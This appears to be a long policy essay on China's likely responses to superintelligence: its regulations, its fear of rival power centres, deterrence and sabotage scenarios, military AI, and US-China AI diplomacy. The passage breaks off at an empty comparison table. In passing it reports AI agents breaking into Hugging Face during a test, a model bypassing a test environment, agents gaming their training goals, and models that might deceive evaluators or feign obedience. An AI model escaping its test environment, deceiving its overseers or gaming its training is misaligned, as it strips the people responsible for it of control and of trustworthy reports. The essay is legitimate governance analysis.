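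A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Leaders who came to expect superintelligence within a few years would no longer have that reason to wait. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, already sees a smaller shift of this kind. She says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, but talk about it more now that the models are near the frontier.

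### What the rules bind

Most of the detailed requirements for licensed chatbots concern what they say. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes security requirements that TC260 issued that year. The main risks include content that violates "core Socialist values", and the first example is incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The company must suspend the account of any user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

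Under the same requirements, companies are to "treat with caution" any model that can deceive humans, self-replicate or self-modify. Chinese technical requirements thus mentioned these abilities as early as 2024. But the passage is less definite than the rule on suspending users, and a company could reasonably claim to have been cautious whatever it did.

Rules on AI agents are becoming more specific. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planners and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say. Framework 3.0 adds an appendix on managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel system. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, needs human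 approval for risky operations, and loses its credentials when it is taken out of service. These controls should help with today's agents, but they would help much less with a superintelligence, which could probably persuade the person who had to approve its requests.

The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the previous version could preview technical standards, and China has since begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Otherwise the law has changed little. AI Safety in China found that a 2025 legal revision on AI gave developers no new binding duties, and that TC260's guide to handling AI emergencies didn't explicitly cover the risks of frontier models.

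Enforcement is also incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework by the state broadcaster CNR, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

The largest gap in China's rules is internal research. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that the public can't use, so a company can train a model of any size and use it for AI research. Yet a system might escape control long before its release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged this danger, calling for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments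 and attack real systems. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has proposed. If officials began requiring companies to report large training runs, that would be good evidence that they had started to fear the systems themselves.

### A rival to the Party

The Party has always been wary of organisations it doesn't control, and its AI rules address this concern more fully than the fear of runaway machines. Framework 3.0 covers ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and "information cocoons", in which people see only what an algorithm predicts they will like. It also lists other countries' export controls among AI's inherent risks, because they can cut off supplies. OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear AI escaping from humans, while China fears it escaping from the state and the social order. This contrast is slightly too simple, since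 the framework covers both fears, but it describes the binding rules fairly well.

A company with superintelligence could be a much more serious rival than any the Party has faced. It might earn enormous sums, understand the economy better than state planners do, and gain access to the computers of the ministries that supervise it. Regulators cracked down on Alibaba when its power came mainly from shopping and payments. They would have more reason to act against a company with superintelligence, and would be less sure of succeeding if they waited.

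Some Chinese scholars already argue that AGI is too important to leave to companies. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the state's job is to keep the search for AGI "politically acceptable, and socially risk-controllable". He thinks China's approach offers stability and control but makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. He also claims China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the Five-Year Plan published three months earlier.

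The leadership could respond to this fear by taking shares in the leading companies, putting officials inside them, or moving their best models to state-run computers. These steps would restrain the companies but might speed up the state's own work. If American intelligence agencies saw researchers disappear from public life and chips move to guarded sites, they could have trouble telling whether Beijing was confining AI or racing to build it.

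China still allows its companies to release open-weight models, which suggests that fear of losing control does not yet dominate policy. Anyone who downloads one can remove its political restrictions, and Beijing can't take it back. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in late October that they did not mean the end of open weights. For now, China's leaders seem to value the influence and business these models bring more than control over them.

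### Jobs and social stability

The framework first covered unemployment in 2025, when its second version added "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists job losses among them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants China and the United States to discuss structural unemployment, which he expects as more sectors operate without people. Local leaders have a more personal reason to worry about unemployment, because Beijing judges them partly on jobs and social stability.

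So far, this worry has led to more speeches than limits on AI. Officials still have to meet the AI Plus adoption targets, and they would probably be held to account more for missing them than for letting their cities automate too quickly. If layoffs led to protests, the government could order state-owned companies to keep their staff or delay particular uses of AI. Neither measure would require it to stop research. The government might even want superintelligence more, since the extra output could pay for pensions as the population ages.

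Beijing has been willing to ban an AI product for social reasons. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued a regulation on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services", such as AI companions, effective 15 July. The final version bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The agencies narrowed or clarified several provisions of the December 2025 draft, which made the regulation softer overall. Companies got a similar concession in the final chatbot rules of 2023. The regulation covers services that imitate people and does not limit how capable the underlying models can be.

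### Zeng Yi and the case for delay

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued in the Party's own media for slower development of superintelligence. He discussed the subject with a *People's Daily* commentator in February 2026, after an open letter had called for a temporary prohibition on developing it. In the excerpts published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he supports much of the letter's reasoning but doesn't explicitly endorse a ban.

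Zeng argues that superintelligence, unlike earlier tools, could have thoughts and goals of its own, many of them incomprehensible to people. A small difference between its goals and human values could then lead to catastrophe. Developers currently teach models human values largely by training them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He wants AI to develop its own moral intuition and empathy, and thinks it is better to "slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

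His warning about training is more convincing than his remedy. People can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, whether or not the system is conscious. But nobody knows how to give a machine empathy or how to check that it has any, and Zeng's field would benefit if governments paid scientists to find out. He also has to explain why China should slow down if others don't. He proposes an international institution and a greater duty of restraint for advanced countries, which would require the United States to agree.

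Other senior Chinese scientists share some of his fears. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In April 2026 he and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Western scientists in London to discuss AI-driven attacks. They warned in a statement that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). A government could act on this warning about misuse without delaying superintelligence.

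Zeng has access to official forums. He helped lead a World Internet Conference report on risks to human survival, and his institute in Beijing runs tests for catastrophic risks. The national framework now describes dangers similar to those he talks about. But his influence on its wording is hard to separate from that of foreign research and the models' behaviour, and officials haven't adopted his main recommendation. Reuters found that China's approach differs from Western calls for a pause, and according to Geopolitechs, academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy.

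The people who draft the standards have different interests. AI Safety in China (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. He has asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but he also directs a laboratory that builds advanced models. The vice-chairs include people from the national cyber-emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, bodies that mostly deal with hackers and crime. These members are more likely to write tests and security rules than to ask the government to stop AI development.

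### Safety work at Chinese laboratories

Graylin reported to Asia Society after his July visit that the laboratories gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutes were paying more attention to it. Developers paid little attention to chemical or biological misuse and considered the existing rules a burden. Several told him that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of compute will skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right that laboratories test less when chips are scarce.

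Triolo, who was at the same conference, was more hopeful because he looked mainly at state-backed institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies how models work internally and wants to test them continuously during development. The China AI Safety and Development Association links several such organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The organisations it links could give the leadership good technical advice, but companies don't have to act on their findings.

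Concordia AI's monitoring suggests that the risks are growing faster than the defences. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The monitor covers 47 models from around the world, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會* (2026), so the trend isn't specific to China. But Chinese models can also get around restrictions, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did when it bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

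Some Chinese companies have started taking their own precautions. By the end of October, Concordia's newsletter had reported a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on Kimi's use for hacking, and work at DeepSeek to stop agents from gaming their training goals. In August, Zhipu (Z.ai) delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

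Zhipu's delay illustrates how far this caution extends. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories deliberately training open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases. Zhipu claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. It was proud of that ability and wanted defenders to benefit, so it delayed the release and kept working on the technology.

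### Whether control leads to caution

Licensing delays in 2023 held up AI companies' products, but the companies could continue training better models in the meantime. The delays are therefore only limited evidence that the Party's attachment to control would make it careful with superintelligence.

The official order of priorities also weighs against restraint. Framework 3.0 calls for development and security together, but it names promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务). This reflects the slogan that development is the greatest security, meaning that a weak country can't protect itself. An official who accepts it can treat any new danger from American AI as a reason to build faster. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, give companies room to make and correct mistakes. Such trials work well for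 most products but not for a system whose first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

The Party's record of control may also make it overconfident. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its AI plans and tightly constrain companies and scientists. Leaders who are used to powerful companies obeying them might assume they could also control a superintelligent system. They could then allow riskier research than a government that doubted its ability to intervene.

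Superintelligence might also appeal to Xi because he wants control. He still depends on officials, police officers and soldiers, who can ignore orders, hide bad news or plot against him. A loyal AI could watch all of them and eventually do much of their work. Since Xi has expelled so many senior colleagues, he might want the system to answer to him personally. Other leaders would have good reason to fear this, but would take a considerable risk by objecting. No Chinese official has publicly proposed anything like this, so it is an inference from Xi's position and his distrust of subordinates.

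The main argument against hurrying would then be that nobody could be sure the AI was loyal. A model that can deceive its evaluators can also pretend to obey its ruler, and Zeng's doubts about current training methods apply to loyalty as much as to kindness. Xi could therefore have a selfish reason to insist on much better safety research before letting anyone build such a system. But he would have to rely on scientists and officials to judge whether the system was ready, and they might say it was because they knew he wanted it.

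## Deterrence, sabotage and military use

If China's leaders believed that the United States was close to superintelligence and that they couldn't catch up, they could try to delay the American project, prepare to live with its results or seek a deal. No state is known to have attacked another's AI laboratories to keep it from superintelligence, so the case for expecting China to do so is theoretical. But China has used several of the possible methods for other purposes.

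### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that great powers would not let a rival build superintelligence alone and would sabotage its project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. Since each side could expect this, neither could safely race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It describes MAIM as the default state of affairs and argues that governments should make it more stable.

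For China to deter an American superintelligence project by threatening sabotage, its leaders would have to notice the project, believe it would be decisive and be able to disrupt it. They would also have to expect the disruption to last and accept the risk of retaliation.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, Delaney puts rough probabilities on a similar chain. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

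Because the last figure is about Washington, the chance that China would act effectively is the product of the other two, or 42%. All three figures are one analyst's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the total to 15%, and raising each by the same amount increases it to 39%. Delaney acknowledges that the figures also depend on one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

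### Noticing the project and fearing it

Delaney expects Chinese spies to be able to follow what happens inside American laboratories, because security there is poor. If AI improved itself over months or years, China would also have time to react. Much faster improvement might surprise China, while much slower progress might never give the United States a decisive lead.

Spies can report what a laboratory has built, but predicting how it will affect the balance of power is much harder. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and officials have little incentive to tell Xi that his priorities are wrong. Even accurate intelligence could therefore easily fail to reach or convince China's leaders.

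Leaders who did notice might still not think superintelligence decisive, because China has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block their use. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could keep changing its precautions. A nuclear power could also respond to threats over its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If Fearon is right, an American superintelligence might greatly reduce China's influence, but it probably wouldn't let Washington overthrow the Chinese government by force.

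China's leaders may not find this reassuring. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, argues in the same collection that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. He lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: irresistible military and cyber attack, invulnerable defence, explosive growth, and control of information strong enough to reprogramme a rival's political system. The Party might fear the last most. When the minister of state security listed the risks of AI, he put threats to the political system first. Fearon calls it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of any view its owner wanted, but the minister might believe in mass subversion long before he believed that China's missiles had become useless.

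### Whether a delay would help

American AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide, so Delaney thinks China could probably disrupt them. The United States could protect or disperse them, but that would take time and money.

Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months. An attack that delayed American development by six months would probably narrow that gap by less than six months, because it would slow Chinese progress too. It would probably end the American releases from which Chinese laboratories learn, along with the remaining chip sales and rentals. Beijing might then have to attack again, at greater risk, to keep the Americans from pulling away.

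Obstruction makes more sense as a way to force a negotiation. Delaney thinks leaders frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on their own AI in return for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged the Americans while it kept racing, they would have much more reason to escalate.

Mueller thinks that rather than attack, China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI belonging to a private company. This strategy fits what China does now, but it would be much less attractive if American companies kept their best models secret or if China had too few chips to run what it stole.

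China would also have trouble deciding when to act. A nuclear attack is a definite event, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and the United States could keep adding chips without ever giving Beijing an obvious moment to object. Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too, and that small acts of sabotage could show Washington where China's limits were. This is plausible when both governments can read the signals, but less convincing when one of them may not know that an attack has taken place.

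### The risk of retaliation

The risk of retaliation is the strongest reason to expect restraint from China. Any serious attack on American soil could lead to war between nuclear powers, and Washington might make that more likely by promising in advance to respond. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and concludes that preventive war over AGI is improbable. It finds that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. On that reasoning, if China were losing the race, it would have somewhat more reason to fear an American attack than the United States would have to fear a Chinese one.

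Covert action might avoid retaliation, but only if the victim blamed something else or couldn't identify a cause. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. China could therefore be punished for something an American model had done. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

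MAIM seems right that states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but the threat of sabotage seems a weak basis for peace. It requires Chinese leaders to be alarmed enough to risk a war yet confident that they could control it. They would more likely rely on espionage, deniable cyber operations and economic pressure, and hope these were enough.

### Cyber operations and rare earths

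Cyber operations would be the easiest option for China to begin. They are fairly cheap, states already conduct them constantly, and the attacker can deny responsibility. In February 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon had infiltrated American communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies this, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions, in a private meeting, to American support for Taiwan.

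The case is good evidence that China prepares for sabotage, but not that it would carry out sabotage over AI. Using its access to American networks would probably reveal that access and lead the Americans to remove it, which would be a loss if Beijing is saving it for a war. It would also give the United States a reason to sabotage China's networks.

Beijing has had more visible success with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of the metals, and some foreign carmakers briefly stopped production. That October it announced much wider controls, under which officials would review case by case any exports meant for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The following month, after Xi and Trump met, China suspended the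 October rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

This is the clearest case of China using supplies to win a concession on technology. Washington gave way within weeks, and nobody was hurt. But the pressure weakens with use, because customers look for other suppliers. Japan did so after China reportedly cut off shipments to it in 2010 over a maritime dispute. Chinese exporters also lose sales, and other countries become more willing to join American controls.

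Limits on rare earths would also work too slowly to stop a project that was almost finished. They could raise the price of new chip factories and data centres, but machines already installed would keep running. Beijing would gain more by imposing the limits years before it expected superintelligence, or by offering to lift them in a negotiation.

### Taiwan and the chip supply

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the processors in Nvidia's leading AI products, although it now makes some in Arizona. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could therefore severely cut the supply of new American AI chips. China would suffer less in this one respect, because its own supply depends increasingly on Huawei and SMIC. Huawei's modest output would matter much more if Nvidia's supply collapsed.

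If superintelligence were months away, an attack on Taiwan would do little to stop the United States from building it, because the Americans could finish with the chips they already had. If it were five or ten years away, losing Taiwan's chip factories could slow them substantially. But Chinese leaders who expected it that late would have time to build their own chip industry, and less reason to start a war. The case for attacking because of AI would be strongest if the leaders thought they had only a few years and no other way to catch up.

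China would be unlikely to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, since they need foreign machines, materials and support, as well as engineers willing to run them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion and reduce China's output by nearly 17% in the first year. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam. Its recent pressure on Taiwan has consisted of exercises and patrols, including exercises in August 2022 in which it fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters.

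Xi might also attack Taiwan if he thought the next few years were his last chance to take it before an American superintelligence made that impossible. His purge of the high command makes this a bad time to try, and he has wanted Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. Still, fear of AI could add to his other reasons for moving early.

A war over Taiwan might spread to AI more easily than the reverse. Mueller notes that China or the United States could then threaten the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish once fighting had started.

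### Nuclear signalling

China could also try to frighten Washington by testing missiles, raising the readiness of its forces or warning that some projects threatened its survival. In September 2024 it launched an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The launch showed other countries that the missile worked, but Beijing called the test routine and attached no demand to it.

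A nuclear threat to stop an AI project would be much harder to make believable. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and threatening to use them over an AI project, when no one had attacked China, would break with that policy. The threat would also encourage the United States and its allies to expand their own forces. Washington might not take it seriously, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, as Delaney remarks.

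A larger and better-protected nuclear force would be a more useful response than a threat. It would make it harder for the United States to use a superintelligence to disarm China, though it would not delay superintelligence. China is already building such a force. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military forecast that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from the low 600s in 2024. The expansion began for other reasons, so more warheads would not by themselves show that Beijing had come to fear American AI.

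### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into overlapping stages. In mechanised warfare, armies gain an advantage from engines, armour and firepower. In "informatised" warfare, the advantage comes from sensors and networks that show commanders where forces are. In "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), AI helps interpret that information, recommend decisions and direct unmanned weapons. The side that understands the situation and decides faster should be able to keep acting before its opponent can respond effectively.

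Xi Jinping called for faster development of military intelligentisation at the 2017 Party congress, and the 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". China's armed forces want AI for surveillance, targeting, logistics, simulated battles, propaganda and groups of drones. None of these uses requires superintelligence, and most require good specialised systems.

Procurement gives the same impression. Georgetown's CSET examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and found spending on practical uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. In October 2025 Reuters reported that several military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also reported that researchers in Xi'an claimed a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. The researchers have a system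 to promote, and their claim doesn't show that the assessments were any good. But it does suggest that the army hopes to buy help for slow or inexperienced staff.

The researcher Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that a few Chinese military strategists expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. Writers in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, have also discussed whether AGI would only strengthen existing forces or change war more deeply. These writings discuss future warfare and are not plans to win a race to AGI, but the army could draw on them if Xi asked why superintelligence mattered.

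AGI might help China's military most by improving its factories. Fearon points out that a clever design needs engineering, production and training before it becomes a useful weapon. The greatest military benefit could therefore go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient. China's manufacturing base would help it do this even if the United States had the better model. Fearon adds that such efficiency gains would require solving political and organisational problems, and that even an extraordinary arms industry would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

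### The Party's command over the gun

Mao wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The armed forces still apply this principle by pairing commanders with political officers and having Party committees make important decisions collectively. This makes a coup harder but can also slow decisions.

Intelligentised warfare strains this system because much of its advantage comes from speed. A Party committee that stops to discuss a response that software proposed in seconds may lose that advantage, but if it approves whatever the software recommends, the Party's control becomes a formality. Delegating more decisions to junior officers would be faster, but the leadership doubts their ability. Official military writing criticises the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy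 troops or handle surprises.

AI could give Xi a direct view of distant units and let him rely less on his generals. But people would still have to train and maintain it, and a hacker or a disloyal engineer might be able to change what it does. A superintelligence that only pretended to obey would threaten Party command far more than any general could.

China's official position, for now, is that people stay in charge. Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and *PLA Daily* argued in 2025 that AI should assist commanders without replacing them. This commitment is easy to make while AI systems make obvious mistakes, but it would be harder to keep in a war if one side believed that the other had let AI make the decisions.

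### American plans to intervene

CNAS's August 2026 report advises American officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. The phases might be hard to tell apart, because nobody may be able to see exactly when AGI arrives. Like a Chinese leader under MAIM, an American president could then have to decide whether to attack without knowing if it was too early or too late.

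Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, thinks China might get ahead through a surprise breakthrough. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that military strikes would be the most dangerous option. He recommends that the government study its options in advance, including military strikes, even ones carried out before China has AGI. He is not urging the government to bomb China, though the headline gives that impression.

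Chinese commentators focused on the proposed bombing. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and stressed Stokes's past job in the White House, suggesting that his ideas could become policy if people like him returned to government. It also acknowledged that he had warned about escalation. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, attributed the proposal to American anxiety, according to the Shanghai outlet 看看新闻. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site for readers in Canada, noted that a think tank doesn't set American policy but said the proposal poisoned the atmosphere.

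Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. According to 聯合新聞網, he called for retaliation against American bases in Asia and targets in the United States, and for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said the aim was to prevent a war, because a firmer and better-prepared China was less likely to be attacked. Hu is retired and often more belligerent than the government, so his post is not a statement of policy.

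None of these responses addresses MAIM directly, but they are relevant to it. If Chinese commentators regard a strike on data centres as an act of war, the leadership has little reason to expect Americans to see a Chinese strike differently. The responses also treat the threat as an American plan to hold China back, and don't discuss whether both countries might have reason to fear superintelligence.

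Chinese military planners would take the proposed exercise seriously, because they couldn't know whether Washington was preparing for an unlikely emergency or had already decided to strike if China got close to superintelligence. The prudent response would be to hide important projects and protect or disperse their computers. American intelligence would then see less of China's work and might become more suspicious. Dispersal would especially hurt China, which has too few good chips and could train models better by pooling them in a large cluster, though that cluster would be an easier target.

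Some American researchers suggest ways to avoid this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, whoever gets AGI first. China could take similar steps with its networks and nuclear forces. Resilience would cost money and slow some projects, but neither country would have to guess the right moment to attack. However, it wouldn't protect either country from an AI that its builders could no longer control.

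## Bargaining with Washington and the wider world

By early December 2026, China had agreed to talk with the United States about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to American officials, it had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. It had not publicly accepted any limit on what its laboratories could build. If China's leaders expected superintelligence soon, they would probably want more from Washington than these agreements provide, although they would also have more to hide.

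### Early offers

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing gave up little by agreeing, since there was no sign that Chinese commanders wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement did not cover software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, and neither government gave the other a way to check compliance.

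China has put more effort into its offers to developing countries. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. The United States did not join the founding agreement in July 2026, so the organisation can't settle anything between the two countries with the strongest models. It could still help China shape technical standards and find customers.

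In his speech to the World AI Conference that July, Xi promised openness and asked countries to guard against loss of control. The promise probably appeals most to governments that can't afford American models or don't trust the United States to keep supplying them. The warning is closer to what American AI companies worry about. The two aims conflict over open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw one after its release if it turns out to be dangerous.

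### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials have since repeated the phrase, and can use it to argue that new American restrictions break the spirit of the agreement.

The presidents did little more on AI than tell their officials to arrange talks. According to an article from Fudan University (2026), the visit moved the subject into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uneven progress and were unsure what the new channels would achieve.

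### The reply to calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei's proposal of 12 September to slow frontier AI was a test of whether Beijing wanted restraint. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about threat narratives and asking for open and inclusive development. The next day, it called for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control". The Shanghai news site Guancha, summarising an Axios report, said the ministry had rebutted the call to slow down and warned against "spreading panic" (散布恐慌).

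In the remarks Xinhua reported, the ministry objected to the Americans' warnings but didn't say what China would do if the United States slowed down. It didn't need to, because the Trump administration had rejected a slowdown as well. Amodei's version of a slowdown would also have left China behind, because he wanted American companies to keep some of their lead.

### Washington in September

On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Bessent had told Axios that he wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. The Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, China's commerce ministry called this the first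 AI dialogue under the bilateral trade consultations. AI was therefore on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, and the Chinese official in charge was the country's trade negotiator.

On 24 September, during a visit to Washington, Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

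Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, afterwards suggested an agenda for the next round in a post that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account said the governments first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if a side fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. The account doesn't speak for the government, although it cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Penalties for failing to report would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced.

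### Shenzhen in November, and after

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that three days later Wang Yi told visiting Americans he wanted more dialogue on AI and opposed treating it too readily as a security matter. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures.

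Xi nevertheless went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Chinese readout of their 19 November meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump, however, rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

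聯合新聞網 reported that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' preview of the next summit, mentions the September and November talks between the presidents but no AI session on the 27th.

Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI regulation is reportedly on their agenda. Parts of the trade truce expire on 10 January. China has announced that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots and their key parts and software from 29 December. The German preview cites a Reuters report that limits on selected AI and biotechnology products will follow. These controls could be retaliation for the chip rule, or something for Xi to trade away in Miami.

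### Two accounts of the same agreements

The American and Chinese accounts are similar on the dialogue and the incident channel but differ on military decisions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts. The American account of Shenzhen comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents it alongside Xinhua's account.

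| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
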